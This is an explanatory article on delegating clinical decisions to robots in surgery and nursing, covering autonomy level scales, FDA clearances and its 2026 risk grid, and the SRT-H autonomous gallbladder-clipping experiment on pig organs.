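# Delegating clinical decisions to robots in nursing and surgery: limits, oversight and approval

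## Clinical decisions, the people who make them and the robots in hospitals

Delegating clinical decisions to robots means letting a robot make decisions about a patient's diagnosis, treatment or care that a surgeon or nurse would otherwise make. The subject involves medicine, nursing, engineering and law, and covers how much a robot may do on its own, how closely a person should supervise it, who is responsible for any harm, and who must approve the robot before a hospital uses it.

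The question of delegating clinical decisions has hardly arisen yet for most robots in operating theatres, because a surgeon sits at a console and the robot's instruments copy the surgeon's hand movements. Other medical machines do more. Some mill bone or reshape the cornea by laser while a clinician watches, and a pacemaker acts on the heart for years with no clinician present. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, argue from such cases that medicine has already accepted autonomous devices without calling them that. Whether they are right depends on what counts as a decision and as autonomy, and people in the field use both words loosely.

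### The four parts of a clinical decision

A clinical decision is a choice about a patient's diagnosis, treatment or care that calls for professional judgement. It has four parts: assessing the patient, choosing what to do, acting, and monitoring the result, revising the plan if necessary. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* explains that engineers use a similar division in IEC/TR 60601-4-1, an international technical report on medical electrical equipment with some degree of autonomy. The report distinguishes generating an option, selecting one, executing it and monitoring it. It does not list assessing the patient as a separate step, although this is often the difficult part.

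American surgeons remove 750,000 to 1 million gallbladders through small incisions each year, according to Peregrin (2025) in *Critical View of Safety Minimizes Risk of Bile Duct Injury*. During the operation, the surgeon has to clip and cut the cystic duct, the short tube that joins the gallbladder to the common bile duct. The common bile duct drains the liver into the intestine, and cutting it by mistake can lead to repeated operations or death. *The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, a 2025 review, attributes most major injuries to surgeons mistaking the common bile duct, or a stray branch, for the cystic duct and cutting it. Peregrin puts bile duct injuries of all kinds at about 3 per 1,000 operations.

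Surgeons guard against the mistake by looking for a "critical view of safety" before they cut. The Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons (SAGES) lists three criteria in its *Strategies for Minimizing Bile Duct Injuries*. The surgeon must clear fat and fibrous tissue from the triangle between the ducts and the liver, separate the lower third of the gallbladder from the liver, and see exactly two structures entering the gallbladder. The assessment is judging whether the view meets these criteria. The choice is whether to cut, dissect further or change the operation, and Peregrin describes recommendations that the surgeon pause briefly at this point. The act is clipping and cutting. Monitoring continues throughout, and if inflammation hides the anatomy, the surgeon revises the plan, usually by removing only part of the gallbladder and staying out of the dangerous area.

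Surgeons revise their plans during operations fairly often. In *Analysis of Failure to Achieve the Critical View of Safety (CVS)*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) followed 41 patients of one surgeon at a hospital in Bhopal, India. In six of them, dense scar tissue kept the surgeon from getting the view, and all six had only part of the gallbladder removed. The series is too small to establish a rate. In a seventh patient, the surgeon did obtain the view, defined in this study as at least 5 out of 6 points on a standard scale. Based on the score alone, the operation would have gone ahead as planned, but the surgeon removed only part of the gallbladder because an aberrant bile duct drained into it.

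In the nursing example, a patient on a ward seems muddled, and the nurse has to decide whether to call a doctor. British hospitals use a score called NEWS2, which staff add up from pulse, breathing, blood pressure and other signs. Under the Royal College of Physicians' *NEWS2 Additional implementation guidance* (2020), new confusion scores 3, which is enough by itself to require urgent assessment. The nurse asks relatives or colleagues whether the patient is more confused than usual. If nobody can tell, the nurse must treat the confusion as new until someone confirms otherwise. The nurse then promptly calls the medical team and checks the patient at least hourly. If the clinician who comes finds that the patient is always like this, later scoring goes back to normal.

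In both examples, a written rule nearly settles the choice once the assessment is complete, so most of the judgement goes into the assessment. A robot that clipped and cut wherever the surgeon pointed would therefore take over skilled handiwork but very little of the decision, while software that labelled the view as adequate would take over much of the decision without touching the patient.

### What surgeons and nurses may decide, and what it means to delegate

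In the United States, state law sets each profession's scope of practice, the acts that its licensed members may perform. A medical licence allows its holder to diagnose, prescribe and operate, without listing specific operations. Hospitals narrow this by granting clinical privileges, which permit a named clinician to perform a given procedure there. A registered nurse's licence covers assessing patients, planning and giving nursing care, and judging when a patient needs another clinician. It ordinarily does not cover diagnosing disease or prescribing drugs, although advanced practice nurses may do both to an extent that varies by state.

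The Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017) sets out which decisions belong to nurses and which to doctors more plainly than most documents. It is British hospital guidance and has no force in American law. At a total score of 1 to 4, the registered nurse decides whether to check the patient more often or escalate care. If any single measure scores 3, the nurse informs the medical team, which decides whether to escalate care. At a total of 5 or more, the nurse must inform the team immediately and request an urgent assessment. So with the confused patient, the nurse decides that the confusion is new, and the doctors decide what is causing it and what to do.

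Delegation means handing a task or decision to another while remaining answerable for having handed it over. In American nursing, the *National Guidelines for Nursing Delegation* (2019), from the American Nurses Association (ANA) and the National Council of State Boards of Nursing (NCSBN), use the word more narrowly, for letting someone perform a specific activity beyond that person's usual role after extra training and a check of competence. Routine work within the role is "assignment". Passing a patient to another nurse is a "handoff", because responsibility for the care moves with the patient. When a nurse delegates, the nurse keeps overall accountability for the patient, and the other person, the delegatee, answers for the activity. The delegatee has to accept the task aloud and may not alter it without first consulting the nurse. Under the guidelines, a nurse cannot delegate nursing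 judgement.

ANA and NCSBN had delegation between people in mind, and the term fits less well when the delegatee is a machine, because a robot cannot accept a responsibility or answer for it. The nurse or surgeon is still bound by their side of the arrangement, but no one bears the delegatee's responsibility unless the law assigns it to the manufacturer or the hospital.

Using a tool is different from delegating a decision. A surgeon who picks up an electric drill still makes every choice, because the drill goes where the hand takes it. Following a fixed protocol is different again, because somebody, often a committee, made the choice in advance, and the person at the bedside only has to recognise the situation and carry out the instruction. Good protocols let clinicians depart from them when necessary. The Royal College of Physicians insists that the score is no substitute for competent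 clinical judgement and that any concern about a patient should prompt an urgent review, whatever the score. A robot can serve as a tool, follow a protocol or make delegated decisions, depending on what it does and how a hospital sets it up, and the physical machine may look the same in each case.

### The robots in hospitals in 2026

The best-known hospital robots are teleoperated surgical systems, whose instruments follow the movements of a surgeon at a console. The da Vinci, from the American company Intuitive Surgical, introduced the approach in 2000. Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics*, call it transparent teleoperation, meaning that the instruments exactly replicate what the surgeon does and the machine has no part in the decision. They regard this as the key feature that won such platforms regulatory approval. Nordqvist (2026), in *Surgical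 robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*, reports that the newest model, the da Vinci 5, gained European clearance in September 2026 for instruments that let the surgeon feel pushing and pulling forces, but that the surgeon still controls the camera and the instruments. As early as 2017, *Robot Autonomy for Surgery* described the da Vinci as capable of fully autonomous behaviour but not approved for it.

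In some bone-cutting robots, the surgeon holds the tool while the robot steadies it and keeps it within planned limits, and in others the robot does the cutting. Gumbs and colleagues explain that in orthopaedics the surgeon validates a plan before the operation and registers the anatomy (matches the plan to the bone's position on the table), and the robot then mills the cavity for the implant under supervision. *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery*, published in July 2026, describes both designs in dentistry, one that keeps the handpiece in the clinician's hand and one that drills the jaw to a plan while the clinician watches.

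Needle-guiding robots are the oldest kind of medical robot. In 1985 a hospital in Los Angeles used an arm called the Puma 200 to place the needle for a CT-guided brain biopsy, which *The evolution of robotics* treats as the start of medical robotics. Many of today's machines hold a guide along the planned line, and the clinician pushes the needle in.

Some hospital robots deliver medicines and supplies, disinfect rooms or guide visitors. Lifting and care robots work closer to the patient. *Advancing healthcare through mobile collaboration* (Wang, Chen and Xiao, 2024) surveys robots that transfer patients, measure vital signs, draw blood and clear mucus from the airway. It finds that nursing robots are present in some hospitals and research projects, and that cost, technical limits, law and public acceptance are slowing wider use. One of the vital-sign robots runs on an Arduino Uno, a circuit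 board popular with hobbyists, so the survey is more useful for learning what engineers have tried than which robots hospitals own.

How freely a robot moves is a poor measure of its part in clinical decisions. A delivery robot can choose its own way around a trolley without deciding anything about a patient's treatment. The da Vinci surgical robot makes no choices itself, but surgeons use it while making some of the most serious decisions in the hospital.

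### Automatic and autonomous behaviour

An automatic machine runs through a fixed programme, while an autonomous one selects actions based on what it senses. Attanasio and colleagues distinguish the two by how they respond when conditions change. An automatic system makes small adjustments to its settings and fails if the change is too large, whereas an autonomous system can replan its task, which requires wider knowledge of the work. For example, an automatic clip applier would close a clip where the surgeon had marked, but an autonomous one would have to work out whether the tube in front of it was the cystic duct.

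By that standard the bone-milling robot is automatic, since the surgeon approved the plan and the robot follows it. Gumbs and colleagues nevertheless rate milling as highly autonomous because the machine, not the surgeon's hand, alters the tissue, though they concede that such autonomy is "programmed rather than learned". They focus on who carries out the act, while Attanasio and colleagues focus on who makes the choice. The choice seems the better guide for questions of delegation. A surgeon who approves the cutter's whole path in advance delegates the execution but keeps the decision. The surgeon also remains responsible for noticing when the plan no longer fits the patient, because a machine following a fixed programme may be unable to detect this.

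Pacemakers are harder to classify. They respond to the heartbeat they sense, so in a narrow sense they select their actions, but only from a few options and within settings that a clinician has programmed. Engineers have built scales of autonomy to classify such cases, but the levels begin at different points on different scales.

### Robots that act and software that advises

Some software assists surgeons without moving anything. It might identify anatomy in the surgeon's video feed or warn that an instrument is nearing vulnerable tissue. Nordqvist expects these uses to arrive well before robots that operate independently. The usual distinction is that a robot acts on the patient directly, whereas a person must act on advice before it affects the patient. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a review from July 2026, recommends describing a system along four dimensions that the single label "autonomous"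 would obscure: what the robot can sense, plan or execute; what the software can recommend; how far the work can proceed without continuous human input; and who sets the goals, approves risky actions, can override the system and remains accountable.

The distinction weakens when people follow the advice by default. Suppose software colours the cystic duct green on the screen, and a surgeon who has seen it do so correctly two hundred times no longer examines the hepatocystic triangle with much care. The surgeon still makes the cut but now relies on the software to identify the duct, although nobody decided to delegate that assessment. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or the evidence should lead one to reject it.

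The design of the work can have the same effect even when nobody's attention lapses. If a change of dose goes through unless a nurse cancels it, a busy nurse's silence counts as approval. When treatment goes ahead even if the clinician does nothing, the software is in effect making the decision, whatever its manufacturer calls it. A robotic arm that stops and waits for approval before each step is closer to an adviser. Defaults can also work in the patient's favour. Under NEWS2, staff should presume that confusion is new, and this default brings a clinician to the bedside.

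### Whose agreement a robot may need

Before a robot takes over part of a clinical decision, several parties may have to agree. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, decides whether a company may sell the robot and for what intended use, which covers its purpose, patients and conditions of use. State licensing boards regulate nurses and doctors, and may object if one of them hands over a judgement that the licence requires a person to make. The hospital decides whether to bring the robot in and which clinicians may use it. The clinician decides whether it suits a particular patient, and the patient can refuse. One party's agreement does not replace another's. A hospital can turn down a robot that the FDA has cleared, and a patient's consent does not give a surgeon privileges that the hospital has withheld.

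## Degrees of robot autonomy

A level of autonomy is a step on a scale that runs from a machine that decides nothing to one that plans and performs a whole procedure. Most writers on surgical robots start from the scale that Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Medical robotics*, an editorial in *Science Robotics*. At the time, self-driving cars had defined levels of autonomy but medical robots did not. Western University (2017), which announced the editorial, traced the idea to a meeting of engineers, doctors and regulators, which may be why the editorial covers regulation as much as engineering.

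### The six levels proposed in 2017

Yang and colleagues describe each level in only a sentence or two and do not always state who does what, so readers must infer some of the roles from their examples.

At Level 0 (no autonomy), the surgeon plans, chooses and acts, and the robot follows the surgeon's movements. Teleoperated robots are Level 0, even those that scale down the surgeon's hand movements, because the instrument still makes the movement the surgeon wanted. The robot stops when the surgeon stops moving. At Level 1 (robot assistance), the surgeon still does all of this and controls the tool continuously, but the robot steadies or restrains the surgeon's hand, for example by blocking the tool at a boundary set in software.

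At Level 2 (task autonomy), the surgeon gives up continuous control. In the editorial's example, the surgeon shows where a row of stitches should go, and the robot sews them. The surgeon does the planning and choosing, then watches and intervenes if necessary.

At Level 3 (conditional autonomy), the robot also plans. It works out one or more strategies, a person picks one or approves the robot's pick, and the robot carries it out without close oversight. Yang and colleagues do not say who can interrupt the robot, though they write that the physician stays largely in control at every level from 1 to 4. They also place a powered artificial leg at Level 3. The leg senses when its wearer wants to move and adjusts by itself, so it does not fit the level well, because the wearer never approves a strategy.

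A Level 4 robot (high autonomy) plans, chooses and acts while a qualified doctor supervises, much as a senior surgeon supervises a surgical resident. The supervisor can presumably step in. A Level 5 robot (full autonomy), which Yang and colleagues called science fiction, performs an entire operation and needs no human.

The step from Level 3 to Level 4 matters most for delegation, because up to Level 3 a person makes or approves the decision, while at Level 4 the robot can make it. Yang and colleagues saw a legal difficulty at the same step. The FDA regulates devices but not the practice of medicine, and a Level 5 robot, and possibly a Level 4 one, would be a device that practises medicine.

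### How autonomous the robots on the American market are

Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, applied a version of this scale to robots that the FDA had cleared for sale. They collected the agency's decisions from January 2015 to December 2023 under 510(k), the route to market for devices equivalent to one already on sale, and De Novo, the route for new types of low or moderate risk. They also searched the FDA's device identification database. One researcher screened 37,981 records by hand and identified 49 distinct robots. The team then rated each robot by its most autonomous capability.

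The scale in the review, called Levels of Autonomy in Surgical Robotics, classifies some robots differently from the 2017 scale. Level 0 means no robot is used, so teleoperated robots move up to Level 1. At Level 3, the robot proposes strategies based on the patient's scans or other data, the surgeon selects or revises one, and the robot carries it out. At Level 4, the robot selects the best plan for the whole procedure, and the surgeon only approves it and supervises. The robot must be able to finish without help, though it may ask the surgeon to step in when it becomes too uncertain. On the 2017 scale, by Yang and colleagues, a robot that picks its own strategy and waits for approval would be at Level 3.

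Of the 49 robots, 42 (86%) were at Level 1, four (8%) at Level 2 and three (6%) at Level 3. None reached Level 4 or 5. The three at Level 3 were:

- **TSolution One**, for hip and knee replacement. Its software plans the operation around the patient's anatomy, and the robot then prepares the bone while the surgeon watches the cutting tool and a monitor.
- **iSR'obot Mona Lisa 2.0**, for prostate biopsy. It proposes where to take samples, the doctor can change the plan, and the robot positions the needle guide and a needle stopper.
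- **ARTAS iX**, for hair transplants. It tracks individual hair follicles, adjusts for the patient's movements and lines up the tool to harvest each one.

These robots make narrow choices about where to cut, sample or harvest. None of them decides whether the patient should have the procedure. Lee and colleagues note that the surgeon must review what the robot is about to do.

The review's own table only partly supports the trend it describes towards greater autonomy. The FDA first cleared two of the three Level 3 robots in 2011 and the third in 2015, so the growth since then has been at Levels 1 and 2. One of the newer Level 2 robots, the TMINI, could as easily count as Level 1, because it is a handheld tool for knee surgery that compensates for movements of the surgeon's hand. All three Level 3 robots had clinical test data, as did three of the four at Level 2, but only 13 of the 42 at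 Level 1 did.

The review left out robots that treat without an incision, such as those that deliver radiation. Gumbs and colleagues include radiosurgery, in which a robot delivers a planned dose of radiation to a target in the brain, among their examples of autonomy already in use. The two sides therefore disagree about how much autonomy medicine has accepted partly because they count different machines.

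The count ends in December 2023, and no newer one seems to have replaced it. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a review from August 2026, still treats it as the most rigorous mapping available. The review also states that no Level 4 or 5 device has reached clinical use, but a search of FDA-cleared surgical robots cannot support so broad a claim.

Lee and colleagues report that the FDA has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices" since 2015, to stress that the surgeon controls the instruments directly and continuously. Seven of the 49 robots do not fit that description, according to the review's ratings.

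### What a level leaves out

Experts assign different autonomy levels to the same machine. Attanasio and colleagues put the da Vinci, like most commercial surgical robots, at Level 0, while Lee and colleagues put it at Level 1. Ratings vary even more for robots that cut bone to an approved plan while a clinician watches. *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery* places the dental ones at Level 2, Lee and colleagues put the TSolution One at Level 3, and Gumbs and colleagues rate orthopaedic milling at Level 4. Some of this variation may reflect real differences, since the TSolution One's software draws up the plan itself. But Gumbs and colleagues describe almost the same orthopaedic arrangement as Lee and colleagues and rate it one level higher.

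Descriptions of the levels also change as later writers repeat them. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a 2026 review, repeats the 6% figure for Level 3 but describes those robots as able to suture or manipulate tissue by themselves. The robots that Lee and colleagues found at that level prepare bone, guide biopsy needles and harvest hair. A level therefore means little unless the writer names the scale and describes what the robot did to qualify for that level.

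A single robot can also work at several levels during one operation. Attanasio and colleagues list the Senhance, a system for abdominal surgery, among commercial platforms with no autonomy. Lee and colleagues put it at Level 2, apparently because it can control the camera automatically and identify anatomy. Rating a robot by its highest capability is useful for tracking what manufacturers can build, but it gives a patient very little information about who will control the surgical instruments.

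The level also doesn't indicate how badly a patient could be hurt. The hair-transplant robot has the highest level in the review, two above the da Vinci, but a mistake with a hair follicle is trivial compared with a mistake near a major blood vessel. Lee and colleagues concede that risk depends on the procedure. Yang and colleagues made a similar point in 2017, warning that Level 3 could have very different implications for a surgical robot and for one that helps someone at home.

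The word "supervised" is used just as loosely. In the 2017 scale, the surgeon monitors a Level 2 robot, a Level 3 robot works without close oversight, and a doctor supervises a Level 4 robot, so on a literal reading supervision stops at Level 3 and resumes at Level 4. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* calls Level 3 "supervised autonomy". In dentistry, Level 2 robots count as supervised whether the clinician positions the arm in the mouth before drilling starts or the robot finds its own way to the site and then drills.

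A supervisor could be a surgeon who watches every stitch with a hand on the stop button, or one who approved the plan an hour ago and now looks at a screen occasionally. To distinguish these levels of supervision, a hospital would need to know what the supervisor can see, how much time there is to react, and whether stopping the robot leaves the patient safe. If the robot stops with a vessel half cut, for example, someone still has to control the bleeding.

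### Why people still want a single scale

The main argument for a single scale is that it is practical. The Register's *Accept for a second that robot surgeons exist* (2017) reported Yang's view that medicine needs a classification to overcome regulatory, ethical and legal barriers, and explained that defined levels make it easier to decide how much scrutiny a robot should have. A manufacturer can print a number on a label, and a legislature or hospital can write a rule around it, such as requiring a surgeon in the room for anything above Level 2. Such a rule would be much harder to write around a long description of each function.

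Lee and colleagues also argue that agreed autonomy levels could help the FDA decide when a new robot has become too autonomous to count as equivalent to an earlier one. Under the 510(k) route, a manufacturer shows that its robot is equivalent to an earlier device, called the predicate. After many rounds of small changes, the newest robot may be far more complex than the first, which critics call "predicate creep".

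These are good reasons to have a scale, but they depend on everyone using the same one, which is not the case at present. Assigning a level to each function instead of the whole robot would also help. *The robotic PIANO*, a 2026 review of robotic surgery and training, recommends describing autonomy by both function and level. It also recommends stating, for each automated function, the conditions under which it works, how it can fail, how control passes back, who can override it and who is accountable. That is too much for a label, but a hospital could reasonably ask for it before buying the robot.

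### The FDA's two-axis grid

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper with a different approach, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It covers devices that use generative AI, meaning models that produce new text, images or other content, and includes a possible grid for judging risk. One axis is what the software does and how independently it does it, and the other is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output.

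In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) describes risk as rising along two axes, activity and consequence. The activity axis has four steps: non-directive information, information that directs action, action under a health professional's supervision, and fully autonomous action. The consequence axis runs from limited to severe.

*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that works for device manufacturers, reports the agency's own examples. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low on the grid, while advice on whether chest pain calls for a trip to the emergency department ranks high, even though the software only provides information. Among functions that act by themselves, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection ranks below starting the orders for a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke.

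The boundary between informing and directing is gradual. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that, in the FDA's view, an output can become more directive as it becomes more specific or personal, even if it avoids words such as "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. In an operating theatre, even a coloured outline on a screen can direct a surgeon without words.

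The grid addresses two weaknesses of the level scale by taking harm into account and including software that never moves an instrument. However, neither axis measures how often the software is wrong, so an excellent system and a poor one can have the same position on the grid. Lenz compares the grid to ISO 14971, the international standard on managing device risks, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. She reasons that less oversight makes harm from a wrong output more probable. But the probability also depends on the number of wrong outputs and on whether the person overseeing the device would have caught them.

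The grid also makes only coarse distinctions between surgical robots. If a surgeon is watching, a robot that ties one knot and a robot that performs a whole operation both fall under supervised action, although the level scale puts them at least two levels apart.

The FDA states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no policy change and sets no expectations for companies' applications. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the agency has not said how much evidence each region of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the three risk classes for devices in American law. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA had received more than 500 comments by October. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), for example,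 supported the two axes but asked the agency to refine them.

The paper covers devices in which generative AI is integral to the output or to how the device works, which excludes a robot that merely copies a surgeon's hands. It comes closest to robots in its questions about agentic AI (systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks) controlling another medical device. Applying the grid to surgery in general therefore goes beyond what the FDA has proposed.

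### A gallbladder removal, decision by decision

The table applies both the scale and the grid to gallbladder removal. It splits the operation into seven decisions and assumes a plausible machine for each, with a surgeon present who can stop it. The placements are the author's own, and neither the FDA nor Yang and colleagues have rated these steps. Levels follow the 2017 scale, except that software that only advises during an operation counts as Level 1, following Attanasio and colleagues.

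| Decision | What the machine does | Level | Activity on the grid | Consequence of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to operate | Software recommends for or against surgery | Off the scale | Directs action | Severe |
| Where to make the small incisions | Software suggests positions | 1 | Directs action | Limited |
| Where to point the camera | Robot moves the camera by itself | 2 | Supervised action | Limited |
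| How to clear tissue from around the ducts | Robot proposes a path, the surgeon approves it and the robot dissects | 3 | Supervised action | Severe |
| Whether the critical view of safety is adequate | Software labels the view on the screen | 1 | Directs action | Severe |
| Where exactly to clip and cut | Surgeon marks the cystic duct, and the robot clips and cuts it | 2 | Supervised action | Severe |
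| Whether to remove only part of the gallbladder | Robot changes the plan and continues | 4 | Supervised action | Severe |

Some of these placements are debatable. A badly chosen incision counts as "limited" because, according to Attanasio and colleagues, it usually means delay or another incision, but a surgeon who has seen an instrument puncture a vessel during insertion might disagree. The camera counts as limited because the surgeon would notice a poor view immediately and could take over.

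The level scale ranks camera control above judging the critical view, which is the wrong order for safety. If the software wrongly labels the view as adequate, the surgeon may cut the common bile duct, whereas pointing the camera at the liver for two seconds only makes the operation two seconds longer. The grid places judging the critical view below camera control for activity but far above it for consequence, which is much closer to how a surgeon would see the two tasks.

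Clipping and cutting shows the opposite problem. In the table, the surgeon marks the cystic duct, so the robot is at Level 2. It would be at Level 3 if it proposed which tube to cut and the surgeon approved, and at Level 4 if it identified the duct and cut it while the surgeon watched. At Level 4, the surgeon would have handed over the most dangerous judgement in the operation, but the robot would stay in the same place on the grid because all three versions are supervised actions with severe consequences.

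The last decision, whether to switch to partial removal, is hard to classify under either scheme. Attanasio and colleagues allow a Level 4 robot to replan the operation if necessary. Lee and colleagues let it make only minor changes by itself and expect it to call on the surgeon in extreme situations, so a robot that switched to partial removal without asking might belong at Level 5. The Bhopal series showed that the need for such a switch is a realistic possibility.

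A robot that performed all the physical tasks in the table would be Level 4 if rated by its highest capability, although it would work at Level 2 when moving the camera or clipping. A hospital that assessed each decision separately could let the robot move the camera and still require the surgeon to decide when to change the operation.

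## What surgical robots have done alone, and how much proof a handover needs

Researchers have already built a laboratory robot much like the one in the gallbladder table that clips and cuts the cystic duct. In July 2025, a team from Johns Hopkins University, Stanford University and the company Optosurgical reported that their robot had clipped and cut the duct and artery of eight gallbladders from dead pigs, with nobody steering its instruments. As of autumn 2026, nobody appears to have published a case of a robot choosing its own movements to cut, clip or sew soft tissue inside a patient. In September 2026, Nordqvist still described such work as being done on experimental tissue.

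### How SRT-H works

*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of two neural networks that drives a research version of the da Vinci. Engineers call each network a policy, meaning a rule that turns what a robot senses into what it does. The high-level policy chooses the next task and writes it as a short instruction in English. The low-level policy converts that instruction into movements.

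The two policies work in a loop. Every three seconds, the high-level policy processes the five latest images from the endoscope, the camera that surgeons pass into the body, according to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The policy then produces the next task (for example, placing the second clip on the left tube), a yes-or-no flag for whether something needs correcting, and a correction. The project page for *SRT-H* (2025) gives "move the left gripper closer to me" as an example of a correction. The low-level policy receives the correction if the flag is on and the task if it is off. It combines this instruction with images from the endoscope and from two small cameras on the instruments, and generates about two seconds of movement.

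Both policies learned by imitation. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a training set of more than 18,000 recorded demonstrations on 34 pig gallbladders, about 20 hours in all. In 5,155 of them, the operator deliberately started with an instrument in a bad position and then showed how to recover, which taught the system to correct itself. Axel Krieger, one of the Johns Hopkins researchers, said in Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) that the method lets a network watch expert surgeons. The demonstrators for this dataset, however, were two non-clinical research assistants trained by a surgical resident. SRT-H learned mostly from one of them, who worked on 31 of the 34 organs.

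The team then tested the robot on eight gallbladders it had not seen in training. On each one, the robot grasped the neck of the gallbladder, put three clips on the left tube, cut between them, and did the same on the right tube. This took 17 tasks: one grasp, six clips, two cuts and eight returns to the starting position. SRT-H completed all 17 on all eight organs. It paused so that people could load new clips and swap the clip applier for scissors, but nobody had to take over.

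The robot still made mistakes, and ZME Science reports that it corrected itself about six times per operation. In one of the team's videos, the clip applier reaches for both tubes at once before a correction sends it to one. In tests, the high-level policy chose the right next task 97% of the time and set the flag correctly 95% of the time, but it worded the correction correctly only 70% of the time. The instrument can usually try again after a wrong correction, because another follows three seconds later. This lets it retry a missed grasp or an open clip, but it cannot undo a cut.

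### What people had already decided

Before the robot started, people had done the work that surgeons worry about most. To prepare the training organs, Hansen and colleagues cleared the tissue around the duct and artery until they had the critical view of safety. They discarded about 10% of the organs because the anatomy was abnormal, for instance where the artery crossed the duct or branched, and kept only those with two separable tubes. They do not say whether the eight test organs went through the same selection.

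The set-up made the job easier in other ways. A third robotic arm held the organ nearly upright throughout, a rack supported it from below, and the camera stayed still. The cystic duct had an open end, which the team clamped to keep bile from running out. It was apparently not attached to an intact common bile duct, so the robot could hardly have cut that duct by mistake, which is the error that matters most in this operation.

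SRT-H took over two of the four parts of a clinical decision, the act and some of the monitoring. It checked whether its instruments were in the right place, but it had no task for checking whether it had the right tube. The left tube came first by convention and was usually the cystic duct. SRT-H also could not change the operation, because none of its 17 tasks corresponds to the partial removal that some of the Bhopal patients needed.

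Kim and colleagues fairly describe their result as "step-level autonomy", because the experiment shows that a robot can string many small actions together on soft, slippery tissue that differs from one organ to the next. Earlier systems mostly managed one short task at a time. The team explains on the project page that long sequences are harder because every task has to succeed, so the chance of failure grows with the length of the procedure. They also compared the full system with simpler versions, including one without corrections and one without the two-level structure, and found that the two-level version recovered better from bad positions.

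### Bowel suturing and operations on live pigs

The best-known earlier experiments used the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot, or STAR, which sews two ends of bowel together, a demanding job because a gap between stitches can leak. *Artificial intelligence in improving the outcome of surgical treatment in colorectal cancer*, a 2023 review, reports that STAR did better than human surgeons on several tasks in dead tissue and in live pigs, under carefully controlled conditions. In later tests on live pigs, it placed 66.28% of stitches correctly at the first attempt.

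STAR had more help than SRT-H in finding its way. Its 2022 keyhole operation on a live pig relied on specially marked tissue and a plan made in advance, according to Fierce Biotech's *Johns Hopkins’ AI-powered, voice-controlled robot performs autonomous surgery*. But STAR worked in a living animal, where tissue bleeds and moves with each breath. Each experiment lacked a difficulty that the other included, and combining them would not by itself produce a robot that can handle both. The SRT-H team stained one organ with red dye to imitate blood, and the robot coped, but dye does not keep flowing as blood does from a vessel.

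On 24 December 2025 the Chinese company Shanghai MicroPort MedBot used its Toumai robot to operate on a live 30 kg pig, according to a company statement reported in The Daily Tribune's *Chinese Robot Makes History by Completing Autonomous Surgery Without Human Intervention*. Firstpost's *China’s AI robot pulls off complex surgery on pig* (2026), relaying the South China Morning Post, adds that the robot clamped and cut the bile duct, completed 88% of the steps on its first attempt and corrected the rest as it went.

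Firstpost mentions no scientific paper or outside review. It also doesn't report how the pig fared afterwards, which matters because a badly placed clip may not leak until days later. Until MedBot publishes its methods and data, the operation is best treated as a company's claim about a single animal. If the claim is accurate, the operation is an advance on SRT-H because the animal was alive.

Headlines about such work often overstate what the experiment showed. A team at the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) reports that its system autonomously pulled tissue aside, picked up gauze and clipped blood vessels in a live animal. MedTech Spectrum calls what seems to be the same test the first "clinical validation" of autonomous surgery, although no patient took part. At UC San Diego, surgeons remotely controlled humanoid robots to remove gallbladders from live animals, so the robots were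 not operating autonomously, even though they look the most independent of these machines.

### Robots that follow a surgeon's plan on patients

The orthopaedic and dental robots described earlier already cut bone in patients, but they make very few of the decisions, so their use does not prove that robots can be trusted with surgery in general.

For a hip replacement, the surgeon decides that the patient needs the operation, chooses the implant and approves the shape of the cavity, even if software drew up the plan. If the surgeon approves a poor plan or matches it inaccurately to the bone, the robot will cut the wrong shape, even though it cuts very precisely.

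Bone suits this arrangement because it keeps its shape. A week-old scan still matches the femur, and a scan after the operation can show how far the cut strayed from the plan. A gallbladder changes shape as soon as someone pulls on it, and inflammation can hide the duct. A plan made beforehand cannot specify every movement, so a robot operating on soft tissue has to keep identifying what is in front of it.

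The two kinds of robot therefore need different evidence. For a bone-milling robot, the main question is whether it accurately cut what the surgeon approved, and we can learn a lot about that from a few dozen careful measurements. A robot that chooses where to clip also has to choose correctly across the full range of patients, including those with unusual anatomy, and showing that it does takes many more cases. STAR's 2022 operation falls somewhere between the two because the robot had a plan but had to carry it out on bowel rather than bone.

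### What eight successes prove

A robot that succeeds in eight operations out of eight could still have a fairly high failure rate. If it fails in a proportion *p* of operations, each independent of the others, the chance of eight successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^8. With a 50% failure rate, such a run would happen less than once in 200 attempts, so a rate that high is hard to believe. With a 10% failure rate, it would happen 43% of the time.

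Statisticians usually set the one-sided 95% upper limit at the failure rate *p* that would give this run of successes only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)^8 equal to 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/8), or about 31%. Eight trials cannot rule out a failure rate that high for SRT-H, but they do not show that it probably fails in 31% of operations.

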